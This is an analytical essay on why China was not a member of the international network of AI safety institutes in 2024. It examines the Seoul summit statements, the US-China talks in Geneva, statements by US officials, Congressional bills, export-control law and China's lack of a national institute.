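| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not invited to the session |
| Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not invited to the session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | At the meeting, did not sign |

The Seoul ministerial statement is the best evidence from either summit that China itself was hesitant. China sent a delegation to the meeting but did not sign. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed, so the organisers were not restricting the statement to Western allies and democracies. Beijing probably could have signed and chose not to, although no one has published an account of the drafting, and China may have asked for changes that the others refused.

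The ministers who signed the Seoul statement planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They also intended to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. A government did not need an institute to take part, so by not signing, China passed up a looser form of the network's kind of cooperation.

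Every founding member of the network signed the ministerial statement, including Kenya, which had no part in the Statement of Intent. China did not sign, and an official drawing up invitations in the summer of 2024 could reasonably have taken that as a lack of interest. But signing was not enough to get a country in, since 18 of the 27 countries that signed did not become members in their own right.

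South Korea seems to have wanted more Chinese involvement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada described South Korea's approach as a cautious attempt to engage China, and reported that Yoon's office thought it could lead to Chinese leaders joining later summits. Their participation would have addressed the split between leaders' and ministers' sessions that kept China out of the Statement of Intent. But the network first met before the next summit took place.

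### Britain under Labour

Labour won the British general election in July 2024, six weeks after Seoul. Darren Jones, who had wanted China in a club of advanced AI nations, became a Treasury minister with no responsibility for AI policy. In October the new foreign secretary, David Lammy, visited Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that month that Britain and China should work together on AI safety, and called Sunak's decision to invite China to Bletchley "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

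The new government had some influence over the network, because the British and American institutes did most of the organising. Any working contacts the British institute had with Chinese bodies during 2024 did not lead to a Chinese seat at the San Francisco meeting, a month after Lammy's visit. Labour ministers may have decided to keep Sunak's distinction between broad talks that included China and testing work that did not. They may equally have left the matter to officials during their first four months in office, in which case Britain's part of the list was still the one drawn up for Bletchley.

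## What US officials said about China in 2024

The United States hosted the network's first meeting and was its first chair, so American officials were well placed to explain China's absence. Several who spoke about China and AI safety in 2024 were willing to discuss the dangers of AI with Beijing but wanted to do the technical work with friendly governments. None of them said in these remarks whether the United States had invited China to join the network or whether China had asked to join.

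### Talks with Beijing in Geneva

The State Department publicly favoured talking to China about AI safety months before anyone announced a network. In February 2024 Seth Center, its deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology, said the subject "truly needs to be a global conversation", according to Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with 'every country around the world'* (2024). Center noted that Chinese companies were building powerful systems, and argued that every country had an interest in a shared framework for managing the risks. He also praised the G7's work on the misuse of AI. He evidently thought a broad conversation was compatible with closer work in a small group, and the British had combined the two at Bletchley.

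Center and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, then led the American delegation to Geneva. On 14 May they met Chinese officials for the two governments' first talks devoted to AI. President Biden and President Xi had agreed the previous November that their experts should meet. A week after the Geneva talks, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network.

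Before the US-China talks on AI risk in Geneva, senior US officials briefed reporters anonymously. In Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024), one official said the talks were not meant to promote "any form of technical collaboration" or joint research on the most advanced AI, and that American policies for protecting technology were "not up for negotiation". The official called the talks "fundamentally different" from the "more comprehensive and intensive" work the United States did with like-minded partners. According to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, the official also said China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

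This briefing is the clearest account of American policy at the time. Officials ruled out technical collaboration with China in the same month that the Commerce Department announced a network for technical collaboration. Applying the same policy to the network would have kept China out, but the official was describing one set of talks and didn't mention the network. The official also said that the United States was competing with China "to shape the rules of the road" but wanted to find out whether all countries could accept some of them.

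The two governments published separate accounts of the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive". The Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and wanted to keep lines of communication open. According to the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the Chinese delegation argued for the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector. It also said it was willing to work with other countries, including the United States, on widely accepted standards. Neither government mentioned safety institutes or joint testing in its account.

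The list of people at the Geneva meeting is evidence that US officials had not simply overlooked China. The White House recorded that Commerce Department officials took part, and that the Chinese delegation came from six bodies. One was the science ministry, whose vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had represented China at Bletchley. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, says that the director of the US AI Safety Institute, which would chair the network, also took part. The director was Elizabeth Kelly. Both governments named departments and only a few individuals, so their accounts neither confirm nor contradict this. Even if Kelly was absent, the Commerce Department knew which Chinese ministries dealt with AI risk and had met their staff, so it had contacts it could ask about China sending somebody to San Francisco.

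Observers disagree about how much the Geneva talks achieved. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting had stalled, and urged both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials in future. Concordia AI was more positive. It credited the dialogue with Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, which they reached in November 2024, the same month as the San Francisco meeting.

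Washington was willing to discuss AI safety with Beijing, so a refusal to talk does not explain why China was left out of the network. The talks may also have made it easier to leave China out, because an official who worried about ignoring China could point out that the two governments were already talking, in a setting that did not require the Americans to share technical work.

### The announcement of the network

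Raimondo announced the network on 21 May, as the Seoul summit began. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she said the United States should work with its partners to ensure that the rules on AI "are written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". She did not name China, but she is unlikely to have meant to include its government among those societies, because American officials had just described themselves as competing with it over the same rules.

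This is good evidence of a motive, because Raimondo ran the department that launched the network and she connected it directly to who writes the rules. It is weaker evidence of a decision about membership, because a government can want democracies to lead and still give China a minor role. The department's description of who could take part was also much looser. It planned to work with safety institutes and "other government-backed scientific offices" that focused on AI safety and were "committed to international cooperation", and it did not mention democracy or human rights. A Chinese state laboratory could have met that description if the Americans had accepted that it was committed to cooperation.

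The United States may have based the membership list on the institutes it already worked with, rather than on the Bletchley guest list. In the release, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the network would expand on collaborations that the American institute had already announced with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU's AI Office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2024) reported that these partners would join the United States in the network, and said that other countries would probably follow. All five had also agreed to the testing statement at Bletchley, so it is difficult to tell which explanation is right.

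If the Americans did start from their existing partners, China would have been left out without any new decision. The United States had no comparable partnership with a Chinese body, and a week earlier its officials had made clear that they did not want the Geneva talks to produce one. China's absence would still have been a result of policy, because officials had already decided against technical collaboration with it.

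### Raimondo's answer on NPR

Raimondo gave her fullest public answer about China the next day, 22 May, in an NPR interview with Ari Shapiro, published as *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"*. She brought up the choice of partners herself. She said the whole point was for "like-minded countries" to limit the risks of AI together so that people could enjoy its benefits. She described these countries as believing in democracy and opposing civil rights abuses.

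Shapiro asked about the phrase "like-minded". He said Chinese delegates had attended the summits but China was not in the network. China also exported its AI technology to many other countries. He asked how effective the guardrails would be if China and its allies did not agree to them.

Raimondo agreed with Shapiro's point and gave it as the reason the United States ultimately wanted "as many countries to participate as possible". She said the United States was "beginning with our like-minded countries" and had "work to do with China". She added that safe AI was in everyone's interest, including that of the Chinese people. When Shapiro asked where the two countries might agree, she suggested the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, and said she could imagine a common standard that would prevent both.

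Shapiro's objection is strong because a network that left out one of the two leading AI powers could do its work perfectly and still miss a large part of the danger. If a Chinese company released a model that could help an attacker make a pathogen, the tests American companies had run on their own models would not protect anyone from it. Countries that bought Chinese systems would also depend on whatever precautions the Chinese developers had taken.

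Raimondo replied that a small group should agree on methods first and then bring in more countries. This approach had some merit. Even the three friendly institutes that tested a public model later that year struggled at first to get matching scores, and more participants with less trust in each other would probably have slowed such work. The most capable systems in May 2024 were also mostly American, and Raimondo told NPR that American models were "the most sophisticated". A method that American companies adopted would therefore have covered much of the frontier.

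But the reply depends on a later step that she did not describe. She gave no date for adding more countries and no condition that China would have to meet. She also did not explain why China would accept rules it had not helped write, especially after she had said that societies upholding human rights should write them. The American lead was also shrinking, as DeepSeek's new model showed when the network met in November.

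The interview is the best public evidence that the Americans left China out knowingly. When Shapiro told Raimondo that China was missing, she answered that the United States had chosen to begin with other countries. She did not say that China had turned down an offer or that it would be welcome once it had an institute. However, the leaders in Seoul had announced their plans a day before she spoke, so she may have been defending a list that British officials had largely drawn up. In that case, the interview shows that she approved of China's absence, but not who first decided on it.

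Raimondo's phrase "beginning with" suggests that China's exclusion was not meant to be permanent, unless she was only being polite. It fits well with a plan to settle the main methods first and then invite China, which would mean the exclusion was deliberate but temporary.

### "Trusted allies and partners"

Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, described the network on 31 July at an event recorded in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She joked that its purpose was to "bring the nerds together". She said that leaders and ministers had made their commitments at the summits, and that the people who worked on models could now compare research and methods. She wanted the network to be decentralised and nimble, and to allow "deep technical conversation between trusted allies and partners".

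Neither Kelly nor the interviewer, Gregory Allen, mentioned China, but her choice of words is still informative. "Like-minded" describes a government's values, while "trusted" describes whether it is safe to share information with that government. Kelly's institute relied on American defence and intelligence agencies for its knowledge of hacking, and it hoped to test companies' models before their release. She therefore had an obvious reason to be careful about which governments took part, whatever she thought of their politics.

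Some of Kelly's other aims would have been easier to achieve with China in the network. She told CSIS that she wanted to move towards "global alignment on what safety should look like", and that AI development did not stop at borders. She also thought members might jointly test openly available models, which would require little trust because anybody can download them. She may have expected the allies to agree first and others to adopt their methods, as Raimondo had suggested on the radio. As an example of the leadership she had in mind, she gave American airline safety rules, which other countries had copied.

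Kelly also gave a small clue about the membership list when she named Kenya among the countries where safety institutes were appearing, which surprised Allen. Kenya had not signed the Statement of Intent, so the American institute was already looking beyond the signatories by the end of July, seven weeks before the hosts announced the members.

### Which scientists might come

On 18 September the Commerce and State Departments announced the San Francisco meeting. In NIST's release, Raimondo again referred to "allies and like-minded partners", but she no longer said what kind of society should write the rules on AI, only that they should rest on "safety, security, and trust". One sentence in a press release is weak evidence that American policy had softened, and nothing else suggests that it had.

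The departments called the ten governments the "initial members", which Adan and colleagues took as a hint that the organisers wanted the network to grow. This fits Raimondo's statement in May that she wanted as many countries as possible to join, though again nobody explained how a new member could do so.

Raimondo also spoke to the Associated Press for *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, published by ABC News. The reporter called China the biggest AI power missing from the list of participants. Raimondo said that the hosts were still working out "exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She repeated her two examples from May, the risks of AI in nuclear weapons and in bioterrorism. She said these were risks "that we are aligned in wanting to avoid" and that every country ought to be able to agree on them.

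Raimondo's quoted words do not mention China. The reporter placed them directly after the remark about China's absence, presumably because Raimondo was answering a question about it. Elmgren and Guest read them as implying that some individual Chinese scientists might take part. That is a reasonable reading, and it would mean that the hosts were considering Chinese participation two months before the meeting. But Raimondo was talking about who might attend. The departments had published the list of network members the same day, and she gave no sign that it might change.

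Her two examples also did not fit well with the network's work. The San Francisco agenda covered synthetic content, model testing and risk assessment. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is a matter for heads of government, and Biden and Xi dealt with it themselves. Bioterrorism is much closer to what safety institutes do, since they test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but these are some of the tests that governments are least willing to share. The United States and China could agree that terrorists should not get such help and still be unable to work together on measuring whether models provide it.

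Some cooperation was probably possible without sharing the tests. Elmgren and Guest suggested that the Shanghai AI Lab or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed think tank, could discuss with the American or British institute how to measure whether a model helps non-experts make such weapons. Scientists would need to meet in person for this, but China would not need to be a member of any organization.

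### Chinese experts in San Francisco

Although China was not a formal member, DigiChina reported that "individual Chinese experts" from institutions doing work similar to a safety institute's joined some of the San Francisco meetings. The article gives no names or numbers and does not specify which sessions they attended. No list of participants seems to be public.

Their capacity is therefore uncertain. The hosts had planned for two kinds of outsider. In September, NIST wrote that the departments would invite experts from civil society, universities and industry around the world to "portions of the event", which could have included a Chinese professor. On the opening day, the U.S. Department of Commerce added "scientists from non-Network governments" to the people it expected, and that group could have included a researcher from a Chinese ministry.

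DigiChina wrote of individual experts and did not mention a delegation, so the experts more likely came in a personal or academic role than as government scientists. The difference matters because a government scientist would probably have needed Beijing's permission, and the hosts would have been dealing with the Chinese state. That would be hard to reconcile with Elmgren and Guest's statement, for which they gave no source, that China was not invited. Inviting a professor would have committed neither government to anything. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because many of China's leading AI laboratories and universities depend on the state.

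According to TIME, the British institute held its own conference in San Francisco that week with the Centre for the Governance of AI. DigiChina's phrase "some of the San Francisco meetings" could conceivably include that conference, but it more naturally means that Chinese experts attended parts of the network's own meeting, which DigiChina had just been describing.

If so, the hosts could hear from Chinese scientists without giving the Chinese government a vote or a share in the network's private work. This resembles the observer status that Adan and colleagues had proposed, without the formal title. It also suggests that at least one organiser had thought about China, though a few invitations to well-known academics need not have involved Raimondo or any other senior official.

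The American speakers hardly discussed China at the inaugural convening. Raimondo did not mention it in her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*. She said that the network had ten members "with more underway", and warned against letting dangerous AI reach "malicious non-state actors", a concern that Beijing shares. Senator Chuck Schumer, in his recorded message, is the only prominent speaker known to have named the Chinese Communist Party as a rival.

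The same day, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a taskforce, led by the American institute, to test AI models for dangers to national security. The taskforce included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others, and one of its aims was to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation. The institute that chaired the network was therefore also taking charge of some of the government's most sensitive work on AI. Its staff could discuss public tests with a visiting Chinese professor without much difficulty, but a permanent partnership with a Chinese government institute would have been much harder to explain to the rest of the taskforce.

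## Congressional and export-control pressure on the Commerce Department

The institute that chaired the network belonged to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls that keep advanced American chips out of China. No statute established the institute, and it relied on Congress for money. Either the department's role in export controls or the institute's dependence on Congress might explain why the department did not invite the Chinese government.

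Export controls explain little about China's exclusion, because they did not stop the department from inviting China to a meeting or sharing public tests. Politics is a better explanation, since the senators who did most to fund the U.S. AI Safety Institute also sponsored a bill that, after amendment, would have kept China out of American-led coalitions on AI. However, no published document links either kind of pressure to the network's membership list.

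### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress had passed no law establishing it, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose without a vote. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described it as existing "on a temporary basis". By the time the network met, Donald Trump had won the election after promising to repeal Biden's order. *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) pointed out that Trump had not said what would happen to the institute.

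The institute was also short of money. In January 2024 four senators, including Chuck Schumer and the Republican Todd Young, asked for $10 million to set it up, according to Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Congress agreed, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* records the senators' thanks. But this was hardly new money. Budget slides from NIST (2024) show that Congress had cut the agency's research budget from $890 million to $857 million and let it move up to $10 million of what remained to the institute.

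The administration requested $50 million for the institute for fiscal year 2025, according to WTTL's *FY 25 Budget Requests Released*. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, warned in May that without additional funding the work would be "very, very tough". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that Congress was cutting NIST's budget while talking about competition with China. Both remarks are in Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024).

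In the autumn, the companies that the institute hoped to test lobbied for it. On 21 October ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, sent congressional leaders a letter with more than 60 signatories, asking Congress to authorise and fund the institute before its session ended in early January. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir; and Lenovo, a computer maker founded in Beijing. They argued that the United States could lead multilateral work through its own institute "or risk letting other countries write the rules". They did not name China, and "other countries" could easily have included the EU.

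The institute's supporters were therefore presenting it to Congress as a way for America to lead. A seat for the Chinese government would have made that harder and given opponents an easy line of attack on a body that needed votes from both parties. It is reasonable to guess that officials feared this, but there are two problems with that guess. The companies sent their letter a month after the hosts had named the network's members, so it cannot have influenced the list. Commerce officials had also gone to Geneva in May to discuss AI with Chinese officials while the budget request was pending, so the department was willing to take some criticism for talking to Beijing.

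### What the bills said about foreign partners

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* was the main attempt to put the institute into law. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it with Young, Schumer and six other senators on 18 April, a month before Raimondo announced the network. The bill also directed the government to form alliances or coalitions with "like-minded governments" on AI standards and research.

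The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), a summary of the bill, lists conditions for those partners, such as adequate research security and protection of intellectual property. It has no clause on China. According to its *Executive Session* (2024), the committee approved an amended version of the bill by voice vote on 31 July, the same day Elizabeth Kelly described the network as a place for "trusted allies and partners".

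The amended bill did have a clause on China. It would have made China ineligible for the coalition until the US Trade Representative found that it was keeping the promises it made on joining the World Trade Organization. The Trade Representative had been reporting for years that China was not, so the ban would probably have lasted indefinitely. Even after a favourable finding, senior officials would have had to send Congress a report that:

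- justified exchanging information with the Chinese government on grounds of national security
- assessed the risk that technology would leak
- explained how they would deal with human rights concerns
- assessed whether they could keep monitoring China's commitments

*How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?* (Tsalidis and Klein, 2024) traces this clause to an amendment labelled "Budd 2", presumably by Ted Budd, a Republican on the committee. The paper came out on 14 November, so the clause predates the San Francisco meeting. The committee most likely adopted the clause on 31 July, seven weeks before the hosts named the members.

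Two other provisions would have made Chinese participation difficult. The coalition could include only countries that "develop and coordinate" export controls and research security measures for AI, and China could hardly have helped coordinate US export controls aimed at it. The bill that the committee formally sent to the full Senate in December would also have barred any organisation under the control or influence of a "covered nation" from using the institute's resources. The defence statute that the bill cites defines covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese state laboratory therefore could not have used the institute's test equipment or, on a broad reading, its methods.

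None of these provisions mentions the network, but the coalition would have shared data and expertise and worked on common standards, and the network's members had similar plans. An official who read the amended bill in August 2024 would have seen that the committee responsible for the institute wanted China kept out of such work. No senator demanded a recorded vote on the bill, so the position was apparently uncontroversial.

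However, the hosts did not treat the bill as binding. It required coalition partners to have "a high level of scientific and technological advancement". China would easily have met that requirement, but Kenya, which the hosts admitted, might not have. The hosts may have considered the network different from the proposed coalition, or relied on another clause that allowed separate work with emerging economies. They may also not have consulted the bill, which was far from becoming law.

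The House had its own bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. It had no clause on China and would have had the institute's successor work with bodies "among allies and partners". Tsalidis and Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, preferred this version because it left room for cautious contact. They accepted that the senators had legitimate security concerns but thought a ban could block technical cooperation when every major AI country needed to take part. They wanted the institute's director to decide when technical talks with China would be safe and useful.

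Congress passed neither the House nor the Senate version. Under the House version, the institute could have kept making its own choices about China. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, killed the Senate bill, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). When Cantwell and Young revived it in February 2026, it still provided for a coalition of allies on AI standards, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

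### Senator Cruz's objections

Cruz was the institute's most powerful opponent, and after the November election he was in line to chair the committee. His recorded complaints were not about China, though one would expect him to have made an issue of it if fear of Congress explained its absence from the network. At the July session he said the bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials", according to MeriTalk. He also proposed amendments, and critics told IT Brew (2024) that one of them aimed to undo protections in Biden's executive order.

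On 21 November, the second day of the San Francisco meeting, Cruz wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on American AI policy. He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British organisation holding a conference with Britain's institute that week, should have registered as a foreign agent. He was concerned that Europeans were bringing heavy regulation to the United States. This letter was more closely related to the network than any other known letter from Congress, and it targeted an organisation from an allied country.

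Leaving China out therefore did not win over Cruz, the institute's main critic, but it may have mattered more to the institute's supporters. Many of the senators who approved AI bills in July repeatedly stressed American leadership and the rivalry with countries such as China, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The department could have lost some of their votes by including China.

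### The week of the San Francisco meeting

Schumer, one of those friends, had asked for the institute's first $10 million and was a sponsor of the Senate bill. In his recorded message to the meeting, he called on the United States and its allies to keep the Chinese Communist Party from writing the rules for AI, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*. Because he was speaking directly to the network, his message shows what the most powerful Democrat in the Senate thought the network was for, or at least how he wanted to present it.

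The message suggests how Schumer would have reacted if the hosts had included China. It cannot have determined the membership, because the hosts had named the members two months earlier.

Young also recorded a message for the meeting, saying that "global collaboration is essential" and that no country could deal with AI's challenges and opportunities alone. Yet he was the main Republican behind a bill that would have barred China from the American-led coalition. He evidently saw no conflict between the two, and calls in Washington for "global" collaboration did not necessarily include China.

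The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual recommendations on 19 November, the day before the meeting. The first of the 32 in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which the commission defined as AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental task. A government running a programme like the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb would not want a rival's scientists near its most advanced models.

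The commission's recommendations on AI and export controls reflect the general political climate, but they do not mention the network and came too late to affect who was included. One recommended that the department tell Congress within 30 days whenever it licensed exports to an organisation on the Entity List. Under such a rule, the department's critics would quickly have learned of any permission to share a sensitive test with a listed Chinese laboratory.

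### The Select Committee and the science agreement

The House Select Committee on China, which the new Republican majority set up in 2023, regularly pressed the Commerce Department on technology. In January 2024, for instance, its chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked Raimondo to consider export controls on G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, because of its ties to Chinese firms. No letter from the committee about the network appears to be public.

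Gallagher and other Republicans had also urged the State Department in 2023 to end the US–China science and technology agreement, a 1979 framework for government scientists to work together. Critics said China had used it to acquire technology with military value. The Biden administration extended the agreement twice for six months while negotiating changes, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024. It was not in force when the hosts announced the network's members or when the network met. The two governments renewed it for five years on 13 December.

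American and Chinese officials could still meet during the gap, because the agreement provided a framework for cooperation and was not required for meetings. The dispute concerned scientific cooperation in general and had no stated connection with the network, but its outcome shows roughly what the administration would accept. Within a month of the San Francisco meeting, the administration renewed the agreement despite opposition in Congress, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI.

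Political pressure probably made officials less likely to invite China, if anyone considered it. They could have seen the political risk without a warning from Congress. But the membership list would have been the same without this pressure if officials had sincerely preferred allies or had reused the list of Seoul signatories.

### What export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls. It can require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad, depending on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Since October 2022 the bureau has required licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened those rules a year later.

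These rules mostly covered hardware and the information needed to design, make or use it. A discussion of how to score a language model's answers involves neither. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that, the week Raimondo announced the network, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for a bill to let the department restrict exports of AI systems themselves, mainly to keep advanced systems from China. Its backers evidently thought the department's existing powers were inadequate, but the bill never became law. The department issued its first specific controls on the most advanced closed models in January 2025, after the San Francisco meeting, and the Trump administration dropped them that May.

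Under American rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough, although the rule does not cover foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. An American official could therefore export a controlled test method to China by discussing it with a Chinese official at a meeting in San Francisco.

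But information can fall under the rules without needing a licence. Most technical information is not on any control list, and Americans can generally share it with Chinese citizens unless the recipient is on the Entity List or will use it for something forbidden, such as making weapons of mass destruction. Unpublished code for marking maths answers would almost certainly fall into this unlisted category.

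### A public test and a confidential one

Suppose that a scientist from a Chinese government laboratory had come to San Francisco and asked the American institute to share two of its tests. The institute's lawyers would have had to ask roughly these questions, in order:

1. Is the information already public, or about to be? If so, the export rules do not apply.
2. If not, is it on the control list for China?
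3. Is the scientist's employer on the Entity List?
4. Is there reason to think that the laboratory will use the information for weapons or another forbidden purpose?

The first request is for the grade-school maths problems that the American, British and Singaporean institutes had used to test Meta's Llama model. Anyone could already download both the problems and the model, so the lawyers can stop at the first question. The institute can share everything, even if the scientist works for an organisation on the Entity List. If the institute has written new scoring code, it can publish the code and then share it freely.

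The second request concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. The American and British institutes had tested an upgraded version before its release and shared preliminary findings that week, according to TIME. They examined its abilities in biology and hacking and found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". The published findings can be shared freely, but the scientist wants the unpublished biology questions, the hacking exercises and the exact methods that defeated the safeguards.

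The lawyers have to check whether the test materials contain information on the control list, which covers some information about producing dangerous pathogens and some about developing software for breaking into computers. If they do, the institute needs a licence to show the materials to the scientist. If the materials contain only general biology questions, the institute may not need a licence, provided the answers to the last two questions are no.

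The second request faces other barriers besides export controls. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, whatever the listener's nationality. Some information, such as some details about nuclear weapons, is classified, and sharing it requires far more than an export licence. The institute could also refuse because people who know the test questions can train a model to pass the test or to hide what it can do. Most of these obstacles would also apply to a Kenyan or French scientist.

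### Exemptions for research and standards

Scientific cooperation with China continued under these rules because they have broad exemptions. One covers published information, which includes anything freely available to the public and talks at conferences open to anyone interested. Another covers "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and that no one has agreed to keep secret. Much of the network's early work, such as comparing how different institutes score the same public test, would qualify for one or both exemptions. A confidential evaluation would not qualify as fundamental research, because the institute has decided in advance to withhold part of it.

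Export controls have a separate exemption for standards work. After the department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers worried that talking to Huawei's staff in standards meetings might be illegal, and some companies participated less. The department allowed such exchanges with Huawei in 2020 and extended the permission to other listed organisations in 2022. It revised the rule again in July 2024, two months before naming the network's members. The permission applies when participants intend to publish the resulting standard, but it doesn't cover the more sensitive technology.

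The Commerce Department had changed its rules so that Americans could keep working on technical standards with listed Chinese companies. Lawyers might have disagreed about whether this exception covered the network's joint exercises, since the network was not a standards body. The Senate bill's limits on the coalition also did not stop anyone from joining an international standards body with Chinese members. The usual argument for these exceptions is that China gains influence over the rules if Americans stay away from standards meetings. One could have made the same argument for admitting China to the network.

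### Whether the institute could meet Chinese officials

No law appears to have barred the institute from meeting Chinese officials or inviting them to San Francisco. Commerce officials took part in the Geneva talks, which is good evidence that such contact was allowed. The department could evidently talk to Chinese officials while restricting trade with China. Raimondo had visited Beijing in August 2023, when the two governments began regularly exchanging information about how the department enforced its export controls.

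Since 2011, Congress has used the Wolf Amendment to bar NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending their funds on bilateral work with China unless a law specifically allows it or they first certify that the work carries no security risk. The amendment is part of the annual act that funds the Commerce Department and several science agencies. When Congress renewed it in the 2024 act, which also gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute its first $10 million, it could have extended the restriction to NIST but did not. The amendment also covers only bilateral work, so even NASA scientists can attend a multinational conference at which China is present.

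The senators' attempt to bar Chinese organisations from the institute's resources also suggests that existing law contained no such ban, since they would have had less reason to write one if it did.

Admitting China would have taken more legal work than sending an invitation. The institute would have needed a plan to keep controlled information away from Chinese participants, and perhaps export licences for some projects. American companies and universities with Chinese staff do this routinely. The paperwork might have discouraged the institute, which had few staff and little money, but the department could have issued any licences itself after consulting other agencies.

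### The Entity List and the Beijing Academy

Once the department adds a laboratory or company to the Entity List, suppliers generally need a licence to send it anything the export rules cover, often including ordinary products they could sell to its neighbours without one. The department usually presumes that it will refuse the licence. It remains legal to meet a listed organisation's staff and to share published information with them, but in practice many Americans avoid listed organisations because a careless remark could break the law.

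In 2019 the Commerce Department added several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and iFlytek, to its Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. These listings would have complicated any joint work with those companies in 2024, but the hosts could still have invited the Chinese government or an unlisted research body.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that later became part of CnAISDA, was not on the Entity List when the network met in San Francisco. The Commerce Department added it four months later, in March 2025, along with other Chinese organisations that it accused of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and chips for users with close ties to China's military. The listing therefore cannot explain China's absence in 2024.

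The department's plans for export controls at the time of the meeting may be more relevant. On 2 December 2024, eleven days after the San Francisco meeting ended, it added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese, and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory for AI chips. The department must already have been working on such a large package when it hosted the network. It could lawfully have welcomed a Chinese delegation in November and announced the new controls in December, but Raimondo would have had to defend both decisions to Congress.

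## Whether the lack of a Chinese institute kept China out

In November 2024 China had no national AI safety institute, and several bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become one. The hosts could legally have invited Chinese officials to San Francisco, but it is less clear whom they would have invited. The network may have lacked a Chinese member simply because China had no institute to join it.

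China had no AI safety institute in 2024, but the hosts admitted Kenya and Australia, which had none either. This weakens the claim that the lack of an institute kept China out.

### Whom China could have sent

According to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), the Chinese government had still made no official statement about founding an institute in August 2024. It was rumoured to be seriously considering one. But several parts of the state wanted to lead on AI governance, and a new body would have needed a great deal of bargaining among them.

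Elmgren and Guest pointed out that, without a single Chinese institute to deal with, foreigners had to work out which Chinese organisations had real authority, and could easily spend their time on ones that had little. An institute with an official mandate could have settled disagreements among Chinese agencies before a meeting. It would probably also have had a routine for getting decisions from senior party officials.

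Several agencies had a claim to represent China on AI, as its delegation to the Geneva talks in May showed. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* lists the foreign ministry, which led the delegation, the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Picking one of these for a seat in the network would have meant the Americans taking sides in a dispute among them. However, Beijing could put together a delegation without an institute when it wanted to talk, as it did for Geneva. The hosts could have written to the foreign ministry and let Beijing choose.

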